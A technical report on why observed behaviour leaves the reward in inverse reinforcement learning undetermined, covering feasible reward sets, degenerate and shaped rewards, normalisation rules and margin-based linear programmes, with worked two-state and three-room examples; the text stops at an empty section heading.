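# Remedies for the ambiguity of inverse reinforcement learning: what each rules out and what remains

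## Why does observed behaviour leave the reward undetermined?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring what an agent is trying to achieve from what it does. The goal is represented as a reward, a number the agent gains at each step. Ordinary reinforcement learning is given the reward and searches for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible over time, whereas IRL infers the reward from observed behaviour. Researchers call the observed agent the expert, even if it isn't skilled.

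Stuart Russell posed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning in 1998. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, proposed three algorithms for it, intended for teaching a machine a skill by demonstration and for finding out what reward a natural system pursues. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a further reason to want the reward itself, which is that a policy copied from an expert works only under the conditions in which the expert acted, whereas a reward can in principle guide behaviour under new ones.

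Many rewards explain the same behaviour, and some of them are useless. If an agent gains zero whatever it does, every course of action is equally good, so a reward of zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour. Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out that several rewards often fit equally well even with infinitely many observations. To separate this problem from sampling error, suppose that the observer knows the environment exactly and knows what the expert does in every state, but does not know the reward.

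### States, actions and values

The usual setting is a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in a state s, chooses an action a and receives the reward r(s,a). The environment then moves to a next state s' with probability p(s'|s,a). These probabilities are called the transitions. A reward received t steps later is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1.

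A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action in each state, or the probability of each action. The value V(s) of a policy is the discounted reward an agent can expect in total if it starts in s and follows the policy. The action value Q(s,a) is the same total for an agent that takes action a first and follows the policy from then on. The two are linked by

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[V(s')],

where E averages over the possible next states. A policy is optimal when no action in any state has a Q above V.

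The rest of this report uses a small example with two states, A and B, and two actions, stay and move, where move switches to the other state. The discount is γ = 0.9. The true reward is 0 in A and 1 in B, whichever action the agent takes. The best plan is to get to B and stay there. An agent that stays in B forever earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which sums to 10, so V(B) = 10. An agent that starts in A earns 0 on the first step and then the discounted value of B, so V(A) = 0.9 × 10 = 9.

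Departing from this plan for a single step lowers the reward an agent can expect. If it stays in A for one step before moving, it can expect Q(A,stay) = 0 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, which is 0.9 less than if it had moved immediately. If it moves away from B, it can expect Q(B,move) = 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 9.1, which is 0.9 less than if it had stayed. The gap g(s,a) is how much worse action a is than the best action in state s, counting all future reward. Both gaps here are 0.9, and the gaps of the expert's own actions are zero.

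An observer who does not know the reward sees an expert move at A and stay at B. The observer knows γ and the transitions, and assumes that the expert is optimal. The feasible set is the set of all rewards under which that behaviour is optimal.

### Every reward that explains the expert

*Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) credits Ng and Russell with first describing this set, using inequalities that a feasible reward must satisfy. It credits Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues with an explicit formula that generates the set's members, given in *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards* (2021). The formula takes a few lines to derive.

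Take any feasible reward r, and let V and Q be the expert's values under it. Since the expert is optimal, the gap is g(s,a) = V(s) − Q(s,a). It is zero for the actions that the expert takes and zero or more for the rest. Replace Q by r(s,a) + γE[V(s')] and rearrange:

r(s,a) = V(s) − γE[V(s')] − g(s,a).

So every feasible reward has this form. Conversely, the formula gives a feasible reward for any choice of V and any g that is zero on the expert's actions and non-negative elsewhere. When we sum the discounted rewards along a path from s₀, the V terms are V(s₀) − γV(s₁), then γV(s₁) − γ²V(s₂), and so on (on average over the transitions), and they all cancel except V(s₀). An agent therefore earns V(s₀) minus the discounted gaps of the actions it took. The expert earns V(s₀) because its actions have zero gap, and no agent can earn more because gaps are never negative.

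The same formula works for tasks that end after a fixed number of steps, with a separate V for each step and no discount; *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses that version. (*Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* prints a plus sign before the next-step value. The derivation requires a minus, so this looks like a misprint.)

In the two-state example the formula gives four rewards:

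- r(A,stay) = 0.1·V(A) − g(A,stay)
- r(A,move) = V(A) − 0.9·V(B)
- r(B,stay) = 0.1·V(B)
- r(B,move) = V(B) − 0.9·V(A) − g(B,move)

The left side has four rewards, and the right side has four free numbers (two values V and two gaps g). Any four rewards correspond to exactly one choice of V and g, and they are feasible if both gaps are non-negative. Complete knowledge of an optimal expert's behaviour therefore gives two inequalities on the reward and no equations. In general, an expert that always takes the same action in a given state gives one inequality for each action it does not take there.

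### What the formula leaves free

The table lists the true reward of the example and five others that explain the expert equally well.

| Reward | A, stay | A, move | B, stay | B, move | V(A), V(B) | g(A,stay), g(B,move) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 9, 10 | 0.9, 0.9 |
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Constant | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 50, 50 | 0, 0 |
| True times three | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 27, 30 | 2.7, 2.7 |
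| Shaped, with Φ(A) = 10 and Φ(B) = 0 | 1 | 10 | 1 | −8 | 19, 10 | 0.9, 0.9 |
| Other gaps | −4.1 | 0 | 1 | 1.8 | 9, 10 | 5, 0.1 |

Setting V and g to zero gives the zero reward. Keeping g at zero and setting V = c/(1 − γ) in every state gives a constant reward c. According to *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, IRL papers usually cite the constant reward when they call the problem ill-posed. Adding a constant to any feasible reward shifts all values equally and leaves the gaps unchanged. Multiplying a reward by a positive number scales V and g by that number, so the signs of the gaps and the optimal behaviour stay the same.

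The shaped reward in the table comes from potential shaping, which adds Φ(s) − γE[Φ(s')] to a reward, where Φ is any function of the state. By the same cancellation as before, this raises every policy's total from s by Φ(s), so the best policy stays the best. Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that shaping always preserves the optimal policies. (They and many later authors write the added term as γΦ(s') − Φ(s). Since Φ is arbitrary, either sign gives the same set of reachable rewards.) In the formula, shaping amounts to changing V while holding g fixed. It can make a reward look completely different. Someone who read the shaped row of the table as a list of likes and dislikes would conclude that this expert loves leaving A, hates leaving B and cares little where it settles.

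The last row changes the gaps and keeps V. Optimal behaviour shows that staying in A is no better than moving, but not how much worse it is. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) gives its own two-state example, in which the optimal agent's choice shows only that one action's reward is at least as large as the other's. The difference could be anything from zero to the largest value the permitted range of rewards allows. Immediate rewards are also a poor guide to gaps. In the gap row, moving from B gives an immediate reward of 1.8, against 1 for staying, but is still the worse action.

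The reward is even less determined when the expert does not visit every state. Suppose that the expert starts in B and stays there, so the observer learns only that staying is the best action in B. An alternative reward could still give 1 in B, but give 0.5 for staying in A and −5 for moving from A. Under this reward an agent in A would stay (for a total of 5, against 4 for moving), whereas the expert would move. The alternative still fits the data, since leaving B yields only 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, against 10 for staying.

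Even in A, the reward is not entirely unconstrained. If the reward for staying there were 2, the value of A would be 20, and the agent would do better to leave B unless the reward for moving out of B were −8 or lower. Skalse and colleagues prove that, in general, the reward is effectively unconstrained outside the states the expert visits, except that the rewards for entering those states may have to be low enough to offset what the agent could gain there.

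Authors differ on whether such rewards belong in the feasible set. *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces* (2024) includes them because what a reward recommends in states the expert never reaches does not affect the expert's expected return. The older definition requires the expert's action to be optimal in every state, including those the expert never visits. *Offline Inverse RL* (2024) shows that, when the observer has only recorded data, a reward is certain to meet this requirement only if it makes all actions optimal wherever the data do not show the expert's action. Such a reward gives no reason to prefer one action over another in those states, and the paper concludes that the strict set is not an interesting target for learning. From here on, the example assumes that the expert is observed in both states.

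### Degenerate rewards and the shape of the set

Zero and constant rewards are trivial and easy to notice, but they belong to a larger family, the degenerate rewards, which also includes less obvious cases. A reward is degenerate if every policy is optimal under it, which happens exactly when g is zero everywhere. If all gaps are zero, every policy earns V(s₀) from s₀, by the cancellation above. If some action has a positive gap, a policy that takes it earns less than the best policy, so not every policy is optimal.

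Degenerate rewards are therefore pure shaping terms, V(s) − γE[V(s')], with one free number per state. Constant rewards form a single line within this family. In the example, take V(A) = 10 and V(B) = 0. The rewards are then 1 for staying in A, 10 for moving from A, 0 for staying in B and −9 for moving from B. Although these rewards differ widely, they give the agent no reason to prefer one behaviour over another. An agent that starts in A earns a discounted total of 10 whether it stays there for ever, moves once and then stays in B, or moves back and forth without end.

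The feasible set is a convex cone, meaning that any sum of two feasible rewards with non-negative weights is also feasible. This is because the values and gaps of the sum are the same weighted sums of the original values and gaps, and non-negative gaps cannot add up to a negative one. In *Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces*, Kamoutsi, Schmitt-Förster and colleagues (2024) prove that this also holds for continuous states and actions. They work with costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed, and show that the cone is closed, so a limit of feasible costs is feasible.

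Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) picture the cone geometrically in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*. They describe each policy by a list of how often, with discounting, it visits each state-action pair. The possible lists form a solid with flat faces, and a policy's total reward is the dot product of its list and the reward vector. A reward is feasible if no point of the solid lies further in the direction of that reward than the expert's point. In the two-state example (with some chance of starting in either state), the solid is a four-sided figure whose corners are the four deterministic policies. Each corner has its own cone of rewards. Together the four cones cover all possible rewards, and the rewards common to all four are the degenerate ones. A search that stops at the first feasible reward it finds may well return a degenerate reward, which gives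 no information about which corner the expert chose.

Some degenerate rewards can be ruled out by assuming that the expert takes every optimal action some of the time. Skalse and colleagues analyse this case. Any action the expert never takes must then have a strictly positive gap, so the zero reward is infeasible if the expert avoids any action in any state. But this depends on how the expert breaks ties, and an optimal expert who is indifferent between two actions might happen to pick only one. The assumption also still admits the true reward multiplied by one millionth, under which all these gaps are positive but too small to matter much.

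If the observer also assumes that the reward depends on the state alone, the feasible set shrinks. Such a reward is the same for both actions in a state, so it drops out of the comparison between them, and the expert's action must lead to the next state with the highest expected value. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Oh) presents this as the key step in the proof of Ng and Russell's condition. In the example, the expert's action always leads to B and the alternative always leads to A, so the condition is V(B) ≥ V(A). Since V(B) = 10·r(B) and V(A) = r(A) + 9·r(B), the difference is r(B) − r(A). The feasible set for state-only rewards is therefore r(B) ≥ r(A), and both gaps equal 0.9 times the difference. When r(B) = r(A), the reward is constant, and constant rewards are the only degenerate ones left.

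### Conventions and assumptions

Anyone who needs a single reward has to choose among those that fit the observed behaviour. Skalse and colleagues say the common response is to add constraints until the data determine a single reward, but they prefer to describe the ambiguity that remains under given assumptions. The added constraints are of two rather different kinds, and researchers do not always say which they are using.

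A normalisation is a convention that picks one reward from a group with identical observable consequences. In the example, setting r(A) = 0 and r(B) = 1 is a normalisation of the state-only rewards with r(B) > r(A). Any two of these rewards differ only by a positive scale factor and an added constant, and an optimal agent behaves the same under all of them, so the choice cannot be wrong.

A restriction is an assumption about the reward that may exclude the true one. One example is the assumption that the reward depends only on the state. Suppose that moving costs the expert 0.5 in effort, so the true reward is −0.5 for moving from A and 0.5 for moving from B. The expert still moves at A and stays at B. An observer who assumes a state-only reward will find that r(A) = 0 and r(B) = 1 fit this behaviour perfectly, and will never be able to tell from the data that the assumption has excluded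 the true reward.

For an optimal expert in a fixed environment, the sizes of the positive gaps in value between the best action and the others don't affect behaviour, so a rule that sets them is a convention. A noisy expert makes large mistakes less often than small ones, so the sizes do affect its behaviour, and the same rule becomes a claim that could be false.

Similarly, a shaping term is harmless only under the transitions used to compute it, so it can change the best plan under transfer, the use of an inferred reward in an environment with different transitions. The true reward and the shaped reward in the table recommend the same actions in the original environment. If the move out of A now fails half the time, leaving the agent where it was, the best plan under the true reward is still to reach B and stay. Under the shaped reward, the agent does better to leave B repeatedly, because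 it collects 10 for every attempt to leave A, including failed ones.

How much the choice of reward matters depends on its use. To reproduce the expert's behaviour in the same environment, any reward that makes the actions the expert avoids strictly suboptimal is enough. For other uses, an arbitrary reward from the feasible set can be a poor choice. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *On the Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, show that a reward chosen to suit the application can outperform an arbitrary feasible one, and that the better reward may lie outside the feasible set.

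## Does fixing the scale exclude meaningless rewards?

The scale of the reward is a convention if the expert is optimal, but not if the expert is noisy, so fixing it loses nothing in the optimal case. Researchers often also fix the scale to exclude the zero reward. Most of their rules do exclude it but still admit constant rewards and other degenerate ones. Fixing the total size of the gaps excludes more of these, though it has a loophole and still leaves a large set of rewards.

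### Six rules in the two-state example

In the example, a state-only reward is feasible exactly when r(B) ≥ r(A), and both gaps equal 0.9(r(B) − r(A)). Below, ‖r‖ is the length of the vector (r(A), r(B)). A general linear constraint has the form Cθ = c, where θ is the vector of reward parameters, here (r(A), r(B)).

| Rule | Zero reward | Constant rewards | Feasible rewards that remain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
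| ‖r‖ ≤ 1 | admitted | admitted up to ±0.71 | half a disc |
| ‖r‖ = 1 | excluded | 0.71 and −0.71 admitted | half a circle |
| r(A), r(B) ≥ 0 and r(A) + r(B) = 1 | excluded | 0.5 admitted | r(B) from 0.5 to 1, with r(A) = 1 − r(B) |
| r(B) = 1 | excluded | 1 admitted | r(A) at most 1 |
| C₁r(A) + C₂r(B) = c, with c ≠ 0 | excluded | excluded only if C₁ + C₂ = 0 | part or all of a line |
| Total gap = 1 | excluded | excluded | r(B) − r(A) = 1/1.8, about 0.56, at any level |

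An upper bound on the norm limits how large the reward can be but does not fix its scale. Requiring a norm of one, a sum of one or r(B) = 1 excludes the zero reward, but any nonzero constant reward can be scaled to satisfy each of these conditions.

When rewards may depend on the action, less obvious degenerate rewards also fit. For example, if V(A) = 10, V(B) = 9.5 and both gaps are zero, dividing the resulting rewards by their sum gives 0.26 for staying in A, 0.37 for moving from A, 0.24 for staying in B and 0.13 for moving from B. These rewards are non-negative, sum to one and differ from each other, yet every policy is optimal under them.

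Control engineers call the same problem inverse optimal control, and they usually minimise a cost in continuous time. Pauwels, Henrion and Lasserre (2014), in *Inverse optimal control with polynomial optimization*, construct a cost of this degenerate kind. A controller chooses the velocity u of a point at position x between −1 and 1, and the point must end at 0. The cost per unit of time is −2xu, the rate at which −x² changes, so every path from z to 0 has a total cost of z² and all paths are equally good. They remain equally good if the coefficient −2 is rescaled. Pauwels and colleagues remark that earlier methods put their normalising constraint on the cost alone.

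Any multiple of a degenerate reward is also degenerate. If the family under consideration contains a nonzero degenerate reward, it contains degenerate rewards of every length, so no rule about length can exclude them all. A linear constraint with c ≠ 0 excludes them all only if C gives zero for each of them. Otherwise, some multiple of a degenerate reward satisfies the constraint.

### Side effects

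A fixed norm also makes the search harder, because the rewards of norm one do not form a convex set. In the example, the constant rewards 0.71 and −0.71 both have norm one, but their average is the zero reward. A linear constraint keeps the problem convex, because the feasible set is a convex cone and the constraint cuts a convex slice from it.

If the weights are non-negative, their sum is both linear and a norm, so requiring it to equal one excludes zero and keeps the problem convex. *On inverse optimal control via polynomial optimization* (Rouot and Lasserre, 2017) does something similar for polynomial costs described by positive semidefinite matrices. It fixes the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries), which for such matrices is also both linear and a norm. However, its family of costs includes constants, and if the end time is fixed, a constant cost satisfies the trace rule while making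 all paths equally good. A positive constant cost is meaningful if the end time is free, because minimising it means arriving as early as possible.

Non-negativity is a restriction unless the observer knows the signs of the weights. Setting one weight to 1 is also a restriction, because it presumes that the weight is positive. In *Online Inverse Optimal Control for Control-Constrained Discrete-Time Systems*, Molloy, Ford and Perez (2020) write the cost as a weighted sum of known functions and look for the weights that come closest to satisfying the optimality conditions. Setting all the weights to zero would satisfy these conditions perfectly, so the method fixes the first weight at some positive number. Molloy and colleagues say that this loses no generality and that they expect analogous results with a fixed norm. They thus treat the two rules as interchangeable, which is right only if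 the true first weight is positive, because no positive rescaling can bring a zero or negative weight to the chosen number.

Suppose an observer of the two-state expert allows a reward of w for each step that begins in B and a separate penalty for each move, and fixes the scale by setting the penalty to 1. The expert's behaviour is then optimal whenever w is at least 1/9. But the true penalty is 0, so no finite w gives the true reward, and the observer can only approach it by letting w grow without limit. If the observer had instead set w to 1 and left the penalty free, the candidates would have included the true reward.

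### Fixing the total gap

The last row of the table extends to rewards that depend on the action. The observer knows the expert's policy, so V is a linear function of the reward: V(B) = 10·r(B,stay) and V(A) = r(A,move) + 9·r(B,stay). Substituting these into the formula for the gaps and adding the two gaps gives

2.8·r(B,stay) − 0.8·r(A,move) − r(A,stay) − r(B,move) = 1.

Fixing the total gap is thus a linear constraint, and it keeps the problem convex. It is also one of the few linear constraints that give zero for every degenerate reward, since the left side is a sum of gaps. For a constant reward this is visible in the coefficients, which add up to zero. For the degenerate reward 1, 10, 0, −9 from before, the left side is −8 − 1 + 9 = 0. The true reward gives 1.8, so it satisfies the constraint after division by 1.8. (Margin methods maximise the gaps in some form, whereas here their total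 is given.)

### The integral constraint

With continuous states and actions, the sum becomes an integral. *Linear Conic Optimization for Inverse Optimal Control* (Pauwels, Henrion and Lasserre, 2014) introduced such a constraint for continuous time, and Kamoutsi and colleagues adapted it to discounted Markov decision processes. Both papers use costs, but the version below uses rewards.

Neither method computes the expert's value function directly. Both search for a reward r together with a function u of the state that proves the expert optimal. Define the slack of an action as

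d(s,a) = u(s) − γE[u(s')] − r(s,a).

The function u is a certificate if no slack is negative and the expert's actions have zero slack in every state the expert visits. No agent can then earn more reward than the expert, by the same cancellation as in the derivation of the feasible set. If u is the value function V, the slack is the gap. The normalisation requires the integral of d(s,a) over all states and actions to equal 1.

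Kamoutsi and colleagues prove that this excludes constant rewards. Suppose that r = k everywhere. Every state then has the value k/(1 − γ), and if u equals this value, the slack of every action is

k/(1 − γ) − γk/(1 − γ) − k = 0.

The integral is then 0, not 1. The same argument excludes any other degenerate reward, because its gaps are zero too. But the argument requires u to equal the true value.

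In the continuous-time version, Pauwels and colleagues have to prove that u stays within limits. They call the certificate v, and they allow approximate certificates because the exact value function may have kinks. The slack may be as low as −ε, provided that a suitable v exists for every positive ε. They integrate the slack over a region of states and all controls. They assume that the expert has some chance of starting in this region and that an agent can travel between any two points in it within a time T.

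Suppose the zero cost passed the test. The slack would then be the rate at which v changes along a path, so v could fall by at most εT on the way from one point of the region to another. Since the agent can travel in both directions, v would differ by at most εT between any two points. The conditions on the expert's paths also force the average of v over the starting points in the region towards zero, so v goes to zero throughout the region as ε shrinks. Stokes' theorem turns the integral of the slack into terms that contain v but not its slope, and these terms also go to zero. But the constraint keeps the integral close to 1, which is a contradiction. Pauwels and colleagues add that the constraint also excludes what they call total variations, the continuous-time counterpart of pure shaping terms. Simpler rules, such as requiring the cost to be positive or to equal 1 at the origin, exclude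 the zero cost but not all of its shaped versions.

### A loophole for unreachable states

The proof in Kamoutsi and colleagues shows that u equals the true value at states where the expert may start, except on a set of probability zero. It doesn't show this for other states, but it then integrates over all states. This is fine if the expert may start in any state. Otherwise, u can be larger than the true value in some states, and the slack there may be nonzero.

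The zero reward can satisfy the constraint if we add a state C to the example. Both actions in C lead to A, no action leads to C, and the expert starts in A or B, so it never visits C. Under the zero reward, let u be 0 in A and B and 0.5 in C. The two actions in C then have a slack of 0.5 each, and all other slacks are zero. This meets the constraint because no slack is negative, the expert's actions have zero slack in every state it visits, and the slacks sum to 1.

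States that the expert could reach but doesn't visit cause no such trouble. In the original example, suppose the expert starts in B and stays there. Staying in B must then have zero slack, so u(B) = 0. If u(A) were positive, moving from B would have a slack of −0.9·u(A), which is negative and so not allowed. If u(A) were negative, staying in A would have negative slack. So u(A) is 0, and the zero reward fails the test. By the same argument, a degenerate reward in a finite problem with exact certificates can pass only if some state is unreachable from every possible starting state.

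The zero cost can also pass when certificates are only approximate. Pauwels and colleagues give an example in which an agent on the interval from 0 to 1 can move right or stand still but cannot move left, and must end at 1. Its starting points are spread evenly over the interval. Suppose v rises by a fixed amount within a thin strip next to 0 and is flat afterwards. The slack is positive only in the strip, and the expert is in the strip only if it starts there. As the strip gets thinner, the expert's average slack goes to zero, but the integral of the slack stays the same because it depends only on v's total rise. The zero cost therefore passes, even though the expert may start anywhere. If the agent could also move left, it could go back down the slope, and the slack would be strongly negative.

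In a finite problem with known transitions, the obvious way to handle unreachable states is to leave them out of the sum. In continuous problems, the agent must be able to travel freely within the region of integration, as Pauwels and colleagues assume.

To compute a solution, Kamoutsi and colleagues approximate the cost and the certificate by weighted sums of chosen functions, with a bound on the size of the weights, and minimise the violation ε subject to the integral constraint. Because this tolerates some violation, the zero reward is permitted, though it scores badly. In the two-state example with a start in A, it needs an ε of about 1.55, whereas the true reward divided by 1.8 needs an ε of zero. If the chosen functions represent the true reward poorly, the true reward's advantage shrinks, and I expect the zero reward to score better in bad enough cases.

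### What still satisfies the constraint

Even without the loopholes, a linear constraint removes only one degree of freedom. In the example, fixing the total gap at 1 leaves both values and the split between the gaps free.

Because the values are free, every shaped version of an admitted reward is also admitted. Adding Φ(s) − γE[Φ(s')] to the reward and Φ(s) to the certificate leaves all slacks unchanged. Dividing the example's true reward by 1.8 gives 0 for both actions in A and 0.56 for both in B. Dividing the shaped reward by 1.8 gives 0.56 for staying in A, 5.56 for moving from A, 0.56 for staying in B and −4.44 for moving from B. Both rescaled rewards have a total gap of 1.

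The total gap can be divided between staying in A and moving from B in any proportion. If the whole gap is on staying in A and both values are zero, the reward is −1 for staying in A and 0 for everything else. This reward explains why the expert leaves A, but it gives an agent no reason to remain in B rather than move back and forth forever. If the whole gap is on moving from B instead, the agent has no reason to leave A. Each reward is degenerate in one of the two states, but the constraint admits both because it restricts only the total gap.

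An even split does not guarantee a sensible reward either. A reward of 0 for the two actions the expert takes and −0.5 for the two it avoids has a total gap of 1 and makes the expert's policy the only optimal one, but it only restates that policy. Suppose the two actions swap effects, so "move" now leaves the agent in place. An agent in A optimizing the true reward would choose "stay" to get to B, while one optimizing this reward would keep choosing "move" and never leave A.

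Continuous problems have many rewards of this kind. If some function g of state and control is zero along all the expert's paths, then the cost g² explains the expert perfectly, because it is zero on those paths and never negative. Pauwels and colleagues give the example of an agent that travels in a straight line to a target at velocity (1,0). Its true cost is the time taken, but the squared distance between its velocity and (1,0) explains this path equally well. For any finite sample of states and controls, there is a polynomial that is zero at the sampled points and positive everywhere else, and this cost explains the sample perfectly. Its integral is positive, so it can be scaled to satisfy the normalisation.

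The constraint does let Pauwels and colleagues select further among costs by adding a penalty on the cost's coefficients, which they describe as essential in their numerical experiments. Without the constraint, a search for the smallest cost would return zero.

### When a single reward remains

In some problems, only the scale remains ambiguous. Li, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Optimal Control for Linear Quadratic Tracking with Unknown Target States*, study an expert that steers a linear system towards a target. The expert's cost is quadratic, with a matrix Q that weights the distance from the target and a matrix R that weights the control effort. If the system is known and controllable, the observed states are varied enough and some further technical conditions hold, Li and colleagues prove that the data determine Q and R up to a common positive factor. Setting the trace of R to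 1 would then leave exactly one pair. The true pair can always be rescaled to fit this rule, because they assume that R is positive definite, and such a matrix always has a positive trace. The assumption of a quadratic cost has already excluded most of the alternatives.

A normalisation can also give a single answer even when the data do not determine one. *Pooled Inverse Optimization* (Ahmadi, Ganjkhanloo and Ghobadi, 2026) considers a decision-maker who minimises a linear cost over a region with flat faces, like the solid formed by the policies of a decision process. If the best decision is a corner, the costs that explain it form a cone of full dimension, and observing the same decision again does not shrink it. Requiring the cost to have norm one still leaves infinitely many costs in two or more dimensions.

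Requiring weights to be non-negative and sum to one can make the data appear to identify a single cost when they are also consistent with others. Ahmadi and colleagues take the region of points (x₁, x₂) with x₁ ≥ 0 and x₁ ≥ x₂, and suppose the decision-maker chooses the corner (0,0). The costs that explain this choice are the combinations of (1,0) and (1,−1) with non-negative coefficients. Of these, only multiples of (1,0) have no negative entry, so the normalisation leaves only (1,0). The data are equally consistent with (2,−1), which the sign requirement excludes.

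The surviving cost also explains the choice poorly. Under (1,0), every point with x₁ = 0 and x₂ ≤ 0 is as good as the corner, whereas under (2,−1) the corner is the only optimum. An analyst who saw only the unique solution could easily think the data had established it.

In simulations with 10 to 10,000 noisy observations of one decision, Ahmadi and colleagues compared the cost vectors their method returned with the true ones. The returned vector made the true decision optimal in 95 to 100% of cases. But the median cosine between the two vectors was only 0.07 to 0.23, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. It did not improve with more observations.

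## Do margins and size penalties select a meaningful reward?

A margin rule selects a reward that explains the expert and makes the gap in value between the expert's actions and the alternatives as large as possible. Every gap is zero under a degenerate reward, so the rule rejects it as long as some feasible reward has a positive gap. Shaping leaves the gaps unchanged, so the margin can't distinguish between shaped versions of a reward. A bound on the reward or a penalty on its size usually decides between them, but too heavy a penalty makes the rule select the zero reward.

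### Ng and Russell's linear programme

Ng and Russell's first algorithm assumes that the reward depends only on the state and that the observer knows the expert's whole policy. V is then a linear function of the reward. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, restate the problem, which in the notation used here is to maximise

Σₛ minₐ { E[V(s') | s, expert's action] − E[V(s') | s, a] } − λ Σₛ |r(s)|

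where a ranges over the actions the expert does not take. There are two constraints. Every difference in the braces must be at least zero, which makes the expert optimal, and every |r(s)| must be at most Rmax.

The immediate reward is the same for all actions in a state, so each difference is the gap divided by γ. The minimum picks out the next-best action. The last term is an L1 penalty, which is the sum of the rewards' absolute values weighted by λ. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains that the penalty encourages a reward that is nonzero in only a few states. Replacing the minimum and the absolute values with a few extra variables gives a linear programme that standard software solves exactly.

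In the two-state example both differences equal V(B) − V(A), which is r(B) − r(A). With Rmax = 1 the objective is

2(r(B) − r(A)) − λ(|r(A)| + |r(B)|).

Lowering r(A) from 0 to −1 adds 2 to the margin and costs λ, and so does raising r(B) from 0 to 1. For any λ below 2 the answer is therefore r(A) = −1 and r(B) = 1, and for any λ above 2 it is zero in both states. (The threshold depends on how one writes the margin. *Imitating careful experts to avoid catastrophic events* (2023) uses the difference in Q, which would make it 1.8.)

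When λ is below 2, the true reward, 0 in A and 1 in B, scores half as much as (−1, 1). Doubling the true reward and subtracting 1 gives (−1, 1), and the offset of −1 comes entirely from the symmetric bound. If the reward had to lie between 0 and 1, the same programme would return the true reward. Zhu and colleagues use the symmetric bound in their main formulation, but their code for tuning λ requires non-negative rewards, so the formulation and the code would give different answers here.

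In a task that never ends, the offset does not change which behavior is optimal. But if the agent were confined to A and could end the task at any time, it would do so under (−1, 1) and have no reason to under (0, 1).

### Why the answer jumps to zero

Multiplying a reward by ten multiplies both the margin and the L1 penalty by ten. If any feasible reward has a positive score, larger multiples of it score higher, up to the bound. If none does, the zero reward is the best available. Without the bound, then, the programme has no solution when λ is small, and even with it, the optimal reward does not shrink gradually to zero as λ grows.

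According to a summary of their paper on Skanda Vaidyanath's website, Ng and Russell describe this jump as a phase transition at some λ₀, with the reward zero above λ₀ and bounded away from zero below it, and say the best λ is close to λ₀. Zhu and colleagues give a formula for a weight at and above which the zero reward is optimal, based on how fast the margin changes as the reward moves away from zero. In the example, the margin changes at a rate of 2 in each state, so the formula gives a weight of 2. In practice, they use bisection to look for a λ slightly below the threshold. They solve the programme at the midpoint of an interval, keep the lower half if the answer is zero and the upper half if it isn't, and repeat.

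The two-state example is too small to show why anyone would want to be near the threshold, so this one has three rooms in a row, with actions left and right and γ = 0.9. The agent stays put if it goes left from room 1 or right from room 3. The expert always goes right. The total margin is 3.8·r₃ − 1.8·r₂ − 2·r₁, and with Rmax = 1 the programme returns the following rewards.

| λ | Room 1 | Room 2 | Room 3 |
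| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| below 1.8 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| 1.8 to 2 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 to 3.8 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| above 3.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Just below the last threshold, the recovered reward has a single goal, which is the simplest explanation of an expert who always heads for room 3. If the true reward is of this kind, the penalty recovers it. But only λ changes between rows, while the expert's behaviour stays the same. The rewards in the first and third rows are equivalent up to scale and offset, whereas the second gives room 2 a reward halfway between those of the other two rooms. This implies different preferences, and nothing in the data supports them over those implied by the other rows.

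The programme also tends to push rewards to extremes. With two actions per state, the margin is linear in the reward, so every reward is −Rmax, 0 or Rmax unless an optimality constraint prevents this or there is an exact tie. The observer can then learn very little from the rewards' relative sizes.

If the reward may depend on the action, the selected reward can fail under transfer. In the two-state example, suppose the bound and the penalty apply to all four rewards, and the margin is the total gap from the previous section. For λ between 1 and 2.8, the selected reward is 1 for choosing "stay" in B and 0 for everything else. The true reward also gives 1 for the other action in B. If the two actions swap effects, an agent can collect the selected reward only by choosing "stay" in B, which now takes it out of B, so it alternates between the two states. Under the true reward, it would remain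 in B.

### How well the programme does in tests

Zhu and colleagues tested the programme on a 16 by 16 gridworld with five actions, where each action had a 10% chance of being replaced by a random move. With λ = 2 and Rmax = 100, the recovered reward had a cosine similarity of 0.85 to the true one, and the best policy under it matched the expert's in 94% of states. The computation took 1.65 seconds.

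Neither number is easy to interpret. Adding a constant to a reward can change its cosine similarity to another reward. For example, (−1, 1) and (0, 1) are equivalent in the two-state example but have a cosine similarity of only 0.71. The constraints make the expert's action optimal in every state, so the 6% of policy mismatches are presumably ties or rounding errors in the solver. Ties are possible because the objective sums the margins over states, so a large margin in one state can make up for a zero margin in another.

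The zero reward also returns if the expert is inconsistent. Suppose the expert in the two-state example heads for B on some days and A on others. Optimality then requires both r(B) ≥ r(A) and r(A) ≥ r(B), so only constant rewards are feasible, and any positive penalty on size selects the zero reward. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) suggest replacing the strict constraints with a penalty for violating them.

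Zhu and colleagues instead split the data by subgoal and require optimality only over the states visited within each segment. They tried this on a 48 by 48 grid where an agent chases a reward that jumps to a random cell each time the agent collects it. The expert took 2,022 actions and the reward moved 48 times. The cell with the highest inferred reward was the correct one in every segment. However, they gave the method the times when the reward moved, and each segment ends where the agent collects the reward, so a rule that picked the last cell of each segment would probably have done about as well.

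### Margins between whole policies

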